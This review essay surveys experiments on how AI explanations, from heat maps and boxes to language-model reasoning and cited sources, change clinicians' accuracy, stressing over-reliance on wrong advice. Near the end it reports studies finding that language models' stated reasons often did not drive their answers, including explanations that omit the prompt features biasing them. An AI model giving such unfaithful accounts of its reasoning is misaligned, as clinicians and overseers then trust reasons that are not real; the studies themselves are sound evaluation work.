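Trust and reliance matter only because they affect clinicians' decisions, which many researchers have measured directly, usually as the share of diagnoses or treatment choices that were correct. In most of these experiments, the AI's prediction changed decisions more than its explanation did, though in a few the explanation clearly helped. The results are easy to misread without knowing what each team compared and how often its AI was wrong.

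### A design that can answer the question

To separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction, an experiment needs three conditions: no help, the prediction alone, and the prediction with its explanation. In a study described by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under all three conditions in turn. They were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The 5.2-point gain from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further 0.8-point gain from the heat map was not.

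In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians first tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces without help. One group then saw the AI's predictions, while the other also saw heat maps and a score for each region of the face. The paper concludes that the help had limited effect on diagnosis, although participants found it useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning.

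The system also has to be wrong some of the time, and researchers have to report those cases separately. Suppose a system is right for 80% of patients, and two different explanations have these effects on clinicians' accuracy:

| | System right | System wrong | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| With explanation A | 90% | 65% | 85% |
| With explanation B | 90% | 30% | 78% |

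An experiment with only correct predictions would show the same five-point gain for explanation A, which helps clinicians judge the prediction, and explanation B, which only makes them more likely to follow it.

The overall figure can also mislead, because it depends on how often the system is wrong. If the system were right 90% of the time, explanation B would raise clinicians' accuracy from 81.5% to 84%. If it were right only 60% of the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy from 71% to 66%. Researchers can therefore unintentionally make a persuasive explanation look helpful or harmful through the cases they choose for an experiment.

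### Chest X-rays with only correct advice

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave physicians only correct advice. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays using written findings and a suggested diagnosis. The researchers varied whether the X-ray had an annotation marking the area the diagnosis was based on, and whether they attributed the advice to an AI or a radiologist. They analysed only six of the X-rays because one was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the annotation from another.

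Annotations improved the performance of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7%, which was statistically significant, and that of radiologists by 3.4%, which was not. These results do not show that annotations help only non-specialists, because the two gains are only about two points apart and the statistical model had no term to test whether the effect of annotations differed by specialty. The radiologists also did so well without annotations that they had little room to improve, though annotations seemed to help them considerably on the hardest film.

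The advice in Gaube and colleagues' experiment was always right, so a physician who agreed with it more often would have scored higher. The non-radiologists rated annotated advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, but their confidence in their own diagnoses hardly changed. The experiment shows that annotations can help physicians use good advice, but it couldn't show whether physicians got better at recognising bad advice.

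### Chest X-rays with right and wrong advice

A team at Johns Hopkins University used cases from the same earlier research in an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024, but added wrong advice. The participants were 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and three-quarters of them still in residency. Each diagnosed eight films with advice from a fictional AI system, which was right for six and wrong for two. Half of the physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. The others saw the patient's film beside a typical example of the suggested disease.

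| | Accuracy with box | Accuracy with example film | Time on advice, box | Time on advice, example film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes made correct advice more useful and took less time to consider. There was no sign that they helped physicians reject wrong advice, but the data on this are limited. A rough 95% interval for the difference, treating every answer as independent, runs from 11 percentage points worse with boxes to 6 points better. If the percentages in the table are accurate, boxes are the better display for any system that is right more than a quarter of the time.

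The experiment compared two explanations, but no group saw the advice without one, so it didn't measure what either explanation added. When the advice was wrong, three-quarters of the answers were also wrong. Because no group worked without advice, we can't tell how many of the physicians who gave those answers would have been right on their own.

The system also stated its confidence in each suggestion, from 65% to 94%. When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the stated confidence was high, and helped radiologists only if it was low. This pattern is hard to interpret because the researchers drew tighter boxes and chose more typical example films when the stated confidence was high, so physicians may have been responding to either the confidence or the quality of the explanation. The confidence figures were also random, so they couldn't help anyone tell right advice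 from wrong.

The researchers were most concerned about "simple trust", their measure of how quickly a physician agreed or disagreed with the advice. Physicians shown boxes scored higher whether the advice was right or wrong, which the researchers interpret as relying on the advice without checking it. They may be right, but the measure divides agreement by time. A box takes less time to look at than a second X-ray, so the score could rise without physicians becoming less careful. The physicians didn't seem to notice the effect of the boxes, since the type of explanation made no significant difference to how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt.

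Three radiologists on the team designed all the boxes and example films. Heat maps from a real model are often vaguer and sometimes highlight the wrong place, so hospitals probably won't see the same gain from them.

### Choosing an antidepressant

Treatment choices are harder to study than diagnoses because several may be reasonable. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues had five experienced psychopharmacologists score 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients. The best choices scored 1, fair ones 0.5 and poor ones 0. Then 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose a drug in each of 17 scenarios.

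Five scenarios had no recommendation. The other 12 had a simulated AI recommendation, which was right in eight and wrong in four. Clinicians saw the recommendation alone or with one of three explanations: a list of features from the patient's history, prescribing rules of thumb written by experts, or a placebo. The placebo stated only that recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes, so it could test whether clinicians respond to the mere presence of an explanation.

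| What clinicians saw | Score, right recommendation | Score, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| With placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| With list of features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| With rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Jacobs and colleagues report that clinicians scored 0.357 without a recommendation and significantly lower, 0.262, with a wrong recommendation and a list of features. With the wrong recommendation alone, they scored 0.298. Scores were therefore 0.036 lower when the list was added, but that difference wasn't significant, and a rough 95% interval for it runs from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.03. The experiment is good evidence that wrong recommendations do harm, but only weak evidence that listing features makes the harm worse.

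Clinicians also made little use of the recommendations, so explaining them had little chance of improving decisions. Someone who always followed the recommendations would have scored 0.667, but clinicians averaged 0.356 with them, almost the same as without them. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who weren't familiar with it at all. The researchers had labelled every recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians couldn't learn whether to rely on the system.

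### Prescribing in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how far advice shifted doctors' prescriptions, but not whether the prescriptions were right. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor had four practice cases and 12 that counted. In every case the doctors saw the patient's data, and in some they also saw what other doctors had prescribed for similar patients, the dose suggested by a system called the AI Clinician, or that dose with an explanation.

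| Information added to the patient's data | Average change in fluid | Average change in vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/hour | 0.04 µg/kg/minute |
| AI's dose | 90 ml/hour | 0.05 µg/kg/minute |
| AI's dose with explanation | 85 ml/hour | 0.05 µg/kg/minute |

These changes are measured by size, regardless of direction, so chance differences between groups of doctors also increase them. The explanation had practically no effect on how much the AI's advice changed prescriptions.

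The explanation's content may be the reason. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. A doctor could learn from this list why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why the group should receive that dose. Several doctors said the listed factors didn't seem physiologically plausible. So although the experiment was a fair test of this list, it provides only weak evidence about explanations in general.

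Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings didn't correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that clinicians' own reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. The conclusion is sensible, and the Johns Hopkins results support it, but how closely a doctor followed the advice doesn't quite measure the explanation's influence, because the doctor might have chosen the same dose without it. To measure that influence, the researchers would have needed to compare each doctor's response with and without the explanation.

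Intensive-care doctors can sometimes overrule bad AI advice even when it comes without an explanation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases in which the AI's advice was often poor. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation made the best choice 56.3% of the time, although always following it would have led to the best choice only 31.8% of the time. Those who received less prescriptive advice made the best choice only 42.9% of the time, so leaving more of the reasoning to physicians doesn't necessarily improve their decisions.

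Explanations did help in a study of insulin doses. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* compared clinicians' decisions without AI, with the AI's dose alone, with an explained dose, and with a deliberately faulty explanation. The dose alone did little to improve their accuracy, while reasonable explanations improved it significantly. The paper suggests that doctors may be unwilling to accept help from a system whose reasoning they can't see. If so, the explanations worked by persuading doctors to follow the AI's advice, which improves decisions only when the advice is good.

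### Survival estimates under a time limit

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 anaesthesia and intensive-care doctors in Vienna estimated the chance of survival for 59 critically ill patients. They read each patient's paper records, gave an estimate, saw the system's estimate and then gave a second one. They had four hours for all the patients.

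The doctors believed that two AI systems were advising them, one of which explained its estimates, but both gave the same estimate for a given patient, based on an existing risk score. The median weight of advice was 0.35 without the explanation and 0.31 with it, a difference that wasn't significant. Doctors didn't change their own estimate in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved it about halfway to the AI's.

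This is only weak evidence against explanations, because the study's explanations were largely made up. The display mixed real and fictional factors and assigned their importance at random, so a careful doctor had good reason to ignore it, and some doctors questioned the factors. The study also measured only how much doctors changed their estimates, not whether their second estimates were better.

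At least eight months after the experiment, Laxar and colleagues asked the doctors how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the system with explanations and 4 to the one without, although the two systems had given identical advice and the doctors had relied on them about equally.

### Explanations that resemble a dermatologist's reasoning

The best result for explanations in image diagnosis comes from the 2025 eye-tracking study by the researchers who built the melanoma system that names and outlines features dermatologists already use. Their first study found no significant gain in accuracy. For the 2025 study, they trained a more accurate system, showed only its highest-confidence explanation, and stopped asking participants to rate their trust and confidence for every image.

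In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, half of them melanomas. They first saw only the AI's diagnosis with each image, then diagnosed the same images with the AI's explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of 2.8 points (95% confidence interval about 0.6 to 5 points, calculated from the reported test).

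The average gain amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was 3.2 points among the 51 participants whose eyes were tracked by webcam and a non-significant 2.3 points among the 25 tracked with a dedicated device, so the two results are consistent.

The fixed order is a bigger problem. As in the first study, everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may account for part of the gain. However, the paper cites research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. Randomising the order of the phases would have solved much of this problem.

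Part of the gain may also have come from dermatologists deferring to the system more often. In the eye-tracking analysis, they agreed with it 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them. The system's balanced accuracy on its own test images was 86.5%, higher than the dermatologists achieved even with its help, so following it more often would usually have improved their results. The headline figure combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it can't distinguish deference from better judgement.

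The eye-tracking data suggest that dermatologists examined the cases instead of accepting the diagnosis, because they looked harder when they disagreed with the system. Without explanations, their eyes paused an average of 14.2 times on cases where they agreed and 19.6 times where they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. The explanations also gave dermatologists more to look at, so the extra pauses don't prove deeper thought.

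### Pooled estimates

The most useful recent pooled estimate comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which combined 33 experiments from many fields, not just medicine. Haag expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much scores vary between people).

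| Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with explanation against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction with explanation against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points. The estimate comes from 7,706 participants, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but bias could. The effect was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. When Haag left out the high-risk experiments, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

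Haag's estimate covers only decisions that can be classed as right or wrong, and only experiments in which different people saw the different conditions. Those rules exclude the antidepressant, sepsis and melanoma experiments. The estimate also isn't directly about clinicians, and it averages over correct and incorrect predictions, so an effect near zero could hide a benefit from one and a harm from the other. Still, it fits the clinical evidence fairly well. Most of the improvement over unaided decisions seems to come from the prediction.

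The 2026 scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five reported an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with the AI's output alone. These results give no reason to expect a much larger effect in medicine than the one Haag found.

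### Why the results differ

One proposed reason is that less experienced clinicians have more to learn from an explanation. The gains among non-radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment fit that idea, but other results don't. Experience didn't predict who benefited in the melanoma eye-tracking study, and in the first melanoma study the more experienced dermatologists benefited more. In the ultrasound study, nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand predicted who would benefit. There is therefore very little evidence for showing explanations only to junior staff.

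Task difficulty looks more promising, at least for images. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, boxes improved most on example films for the two films that physicians most often got wrong despite correct advice. Accuracy rose from 46% to 64% for a rib fracture and from 80% to 97% for a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. A physician who has overlooked a fracture may recognise it immediately once a box shows where it is. The sepsis explanations may have had so little effect because they listed facts from a record that the doctor had just read.

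A box around healthy lung didn't help physicians reject a false diagnosis, although by the same reasoning it should have, because they could see that nothing was there. When the system wrongly diagnosed pneumonia on a normal film, six of 28 physicians with boxes gave the right answer, compared with 11 of 28 with example films. These numbers are small, but they suggest that it's easier to confirm a finding someone points to than to decide that it doesn't exist.

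The system's accuracy determines how much clinicians gain by deferring to it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did better than either alone when the person was better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The clinical experiments also differ widely in how often the advice was right: always in Gaube and colleagues' study, three-quarters of the time at Johns Hopkins, two-thirds in the antidepressant study, and half the time in the *JAMA* study if its biased models count as wrong. Their main results would probably differ even if clinicians responded to explanations in the same way.

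The evidence on time pressure is poor. Laxar and colleagues suggest their time limit as one reason explanations had no effect, but the typical doctor used only three of the four hours available. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, professionals who agreed with the tool took a median of 38 seconds with an explanation and 48 without. When they disagreed, they took 84 seconds with an explanation and 61 without, although that difference wasn't significant. The paper attributes the faster decisions to over-reliance, but explanations appeared only in the last five of ten cases, so practice could have sped people up. Neither study tested time pressure directly by giving some clinicians less time than others.

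The form of the explanation can matter, since boxes worked better than example films when the advice was right. But no form is consistently best. Haag found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 physicians found decision trees less demanding and preferred highlighted text, but the format had no detectable effect on their accuracy. In a dermatology experiment published in August 2026, clinicians resisted wrong advice best when they saw no explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

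The quality of the explanation may matter more than its form. Radiologists designed the boxes that worked well at Johns Hopkins, while the disappointing explanations in Vienna contained random numbers and those for sepsis didn't explain the dose. Poor explanations could account for the last two results, but they are a less convincing reason for the antidepressant result, since experts wrote those rules of thumb and clinicians still did no better with them than with a correct recommendation alone. Researchers could settle the question by keeping the advice the same and varying only the quality of the explanation, as the insulin study did with its faulty version.

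## Explanations written by language models

A heat map shows a dermatologist which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the dermatologist has to work out why. A language model can write out the reason in clinical terms, for example that a mole looks suspicious because one half doesn't match the other. It can also include medical knowledge that isn't in the patient's record, such as which cancers tend to spread to the liver.

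One model may make the prediction and another write the explanation. In the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, an image classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote reasons for it. When the classifier misclassified an atypical but harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V matched the mole's features to the usual criteria for melanoma, though it could probably have written reasons for the opposite diagnosis too.

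Using one model for both jobs doesn't guarantee sound explanations either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

The strongest evidence that written reasons help clinicians comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed each diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

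The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no help, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a plain diagnosis, five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no help (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
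| Five possible diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a plain diagnosis. The explanation's added effect was much larger here than in most of the experiments with heat maps and attributions, but its 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true effect could be very small.

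The plain diagnoses included some reasoning. They averaged 63 words, and some restated the findings. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, a woman has a mass in one eye and signs of cancer elsewhere in her body. The plain output describes her scans and suggests that the cancer probably began in the eye, possibly as a melanoma. The step-by-step output gives a definite diagnosis of metastatic melanoma of the eye, and most of its reasoning repeats the case description. A radiologist could have done better with the step-by-step output just because it was more definite.

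### Better reasons or better diagnoses

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 in the plain format. The extra case was worth five percentage points of each radiologist's score. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten. If up to a third of the plain-diagnosis group solved the extra case despite wrong advice, the better diagnosis alone would account for roughly 3 to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference.

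Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways. They first ran a regression that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain diagnosis (95% interval 1.1 to 2.5).

Spitzer and colleagues then looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, for both the diagnosis and the explanation. Judging from the percentages they report, that left eight cases. Accuracy on these was 77.6% without help, 89.6% with a plain diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with five possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They rightly point out that this check excludes the cases in which help made the most difference. The remaining cases were also easy enough that there was little room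 to improve. But the regression is also weak, because it seems to treat correct advice as equally valuable on easy and hard cases. Together, the two checks leave it uncertain whether the reasoning itself helped.

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4's step-by-step output 30.4% of the time and its plain output 30.6% of the time. These data don't show that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes, although the researchers believe it did. It looks protective only compared with the list of five diagnoses, where radiologists followed the wrong first choice 80.0% of the time in the same situation.

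Radiologists also didn't seem to penalise faulty step-by-step explanations. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 94.0% of the time if the explanation was wrong and 90.8% of the time if it was right. With the plain format, the corresponding figures were 81.2% and 90.1%. So apart from the extra correct diagnosis, the gain may have come from radiologists accepting right answers more readily, including some with faulty reasons. GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, so anything that persuaded them to follow it more often would probably have raised their scores.

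### Lay people and skin images

Xu and colleagues reported results separately for right and wrong advice, which makes persuasion easier to see. Their study appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same main figures for lay people as the preprint.

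In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph with and without the AI, which was right on ten and wrong on two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The table shows how many percentage points the AI added to people's accuracy.

| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
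|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, as we'd expect if the explanations made people follow the AI without making them better at judging it.

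Written explanations also had the highest overall gain, although the displays didn't differ significantly on that measure. Written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points over the prediction alone when the AI was right, and they lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would improve average accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time. But average accuracy gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm about a harmless mole.

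The quality of the written explanations didn't seem to matter much. When the AI was right, people did about 12 points better with a written explanation that dermatologists had scored as low quality than with a heat map. GPT-4V rarely described features that weren't in the image. More often, it presented an ambiguous feature as a clear sign of disease, which someone without training is unlikely to notice. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

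Written explanations can help people recognise mistakes in other tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Adding a language model's explanation to its prediction raised participants' accuracy from 62.5% to 89.2% when the model was right, and from 27.5% to 47.5% when it was wrong. Overall, participants who saw explanations were 72.5% accurate, compared with 60% for the model alone. One likely reason explanations helped here is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument, whereas a lay person can't check whether a mole's border is irregular enough to matter.

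### Primary care physicians

Physicians are better able to check such claims, and Xu and colleagues' second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians on a much harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 images drawn from a set covering 34 skin conditions, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without the AI, and using it raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

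Physicians gained most from the prediction alone. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) says the published article reports a gain of 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT News) reports that clinicians performed best with no explanation. However, the 8.1-point difference wasn't statistically significant, and the preprint's 95% interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. The explanations may have reduced the gain, or they may have made no difference.

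Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by about two points or less, whichever display they saw. Xu told MIT News that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. The experiment was a weak test of this plausible account, because physicians who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. If the images with wrong advice were as hard for them as the rest, their accuracy could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, whereas lay people's fell by up to 21.1. A physician who switched from another wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would also appear unaffected, since their accuracy would not change.

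A group of 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, so clinical experience probably offers some protection against the AI's mistakes.

The study also classed participants as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right. Deferential participants had done worse without the AI, which Zewe's article presents as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This result follows partly from the definition, because someone who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis but makes a different mistake also counts as deferential, and less skilled people make more mistakes.

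One benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, a statistically significant difference. This could be useful even if the explanations don't improve the first diagnosis, because physicians who know when they are unsure can ask a dermatologist.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

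Clinicians can't compare the AI's diagnosis with their own if they haven't formed one yet. Xu and colleagues therefore also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Half diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's answer. The others saw the answer first, then reconsidered their diagnosis after it disappeared.

Whether the AI's answer came before or after the participant's own made almost no difference to final accuracy, with gaps of 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 for physicians, neither significant. But more participants were deferential when the AI's answer came first. The largest increase among physicians was 19.0 points, for those who saw written explanations. Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice. That may be right, but the increase amounts to three or four people, because the 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of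 display and order, with about 19 in each.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the order in a more realistic collaboration. In the trial, 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The system gave its own analysis, then listed the physician's diagnoses and its own in a table, with the evidence for and against each. Physicians could then ask it questions.

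Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the AI's opinion second and 85% when they saw it first. The three-point difference wasn't significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored at least as high as either group, so here, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, physicians usually had more to gain than to lose by deferring to it.

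In the trial, the physician's answers could also influence the AI. The system had instructions to analyse each case independently, but the AI could see the physician's answers when the physician went first. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A physician might mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. Hospitals could avoid the problem by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

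In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's second opinion. The trial didn't separate the effect of the AI's reasons from that of its diagnoses.

### Answers with cited sources

The radiology, dermatology and collaboration studies all used versions of GPT-4, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Better models give wrong advice less often, but their explanations for it may be more convincing, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect matters more.

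The newest language models can still be worse at diagnosis than older, specialised image classifiers. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (October 2026), the dermatologist Lynch gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 images of 200 skin lesions that had been hard enough to diagnose that they needed a biopsy. Each model chose the right diagnosis from six possibilities about 42% of the time, compared with 62% for an image network designed in 2015 and retrained on skin images. For now, this is a good reason to have a specialised classifier make the diagnosis and a language model explain it, even though the language model had no part in the diagnosis.

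*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested another kind of written support, passages from medical sources. Its system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers questions, and cites the passages it used. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a hospital could install itself. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and kept or changed their own.

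Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they disagreed with CORA, what they did depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported its answer.

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
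| CORA wrong, physician right: physician held firm | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

It made sense for physicians to judge the sources. When most of the physicians who checked a question found a supporting source, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. A passage can still mislead them if it is about the right disease but doesn't establish the answer.

But the table doesn't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to rate a source as supportive. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the quality of the sources or include a group that saw the answer without sources. The most worrying figure also comes from only 23 decisions.

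### Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

A clinician can check a cited passage by reading it, but a model's list of reasons gives no direct evidence of how the model reached its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues, who used features of the prompt to bias models' answers. The models' explanations never mentioned those features.

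Removal tests work on written reasons too. In September 2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* applied one to six language models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers deleted one concept at a time from the question and counted it as causal if the answer changed:

$$\text{CFS}=\frac{\text{number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer}}{\text{number of cited concepts}}$$

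One question used to calculate a causal faithfulness score (CFS) described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts. Deleting the jaw and palate from the question did not change its answer, but deleting the heart defect did. Three of the five concepts passed the test because deleting them changed the answer, which gave a score of 0.6.

That result was unusually good. Overall, only 23.3% of cited concepts passed, and the average for each model ranged from about 13% to 33%. MedGemma, the most accurate model, answered 87% of questions correctly, but only 23% of its cited concepts passed.

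These figures probably understate how much the cited findings matter, because removal tests miss findings that can substitute for one another. If a patient has three signs of a heart attack and any two are enough to diagnose it, deleting one at a time won't change the answer.

This could also explain why cited concepts passed more often when the answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). The researchers suggest that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But easy questions tend to contain several clues to the right answer, while a model that is unsure may change its answer after almost any edit. Some changes may not be due to the edit, because the models sometimes changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question word for word. Deleting related findings together, and comparing the results with repeats of the original question,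 would help separate these possibilities.

Other researchers alter the reasoning instead of the question. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a test that blanks out one step of a model's written reasoning at a time and runs the model again. A step counts as causal if the answer changes. The test also records how often removing a step makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. *A rubric landscape* recommends the design as a template but cautions that a changed answer doesn't prove the original explanation was faithful. The model might give a different answer simply because the text has a gap in it.

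The largest of these tests, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), covered 14 models and four sets of medical questions. After 72.9% of clinically meaningful edits to a question, the model ignored the new evidence in its reasoning and kept its answer. Two clinicians who reviewed the edits judged that keeping the answer was usually defensible. Reasoning that ignores a change in the patient's condition is harder to defend.

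Corrupting the written reasoning also left the models' accuracy about the same, and asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't make them more accurate than asking for the answer directly. The reasoning therefore seems to have contributed little to most of these models' answers. But two models, Meditron-7B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, ignored far fewer of the edits than the rest (26% and 51%).

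The reasons a language model gives can be useful even if they didn't affect its answer. If GPT-4 writes that a scan shows masses in the liver, a radiologist can check the liver for them, whether or not the masses affected GPT-4's diagnosis.

### Reports that cite tests nobody did

When a language model writes up another model's attributions, there can be errors in the attributions or in the write-up. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, from October 2026, measured both for a model that predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. The model's inputs included brain scans, spinal fluid tests and genetic tests, which many patients never have.

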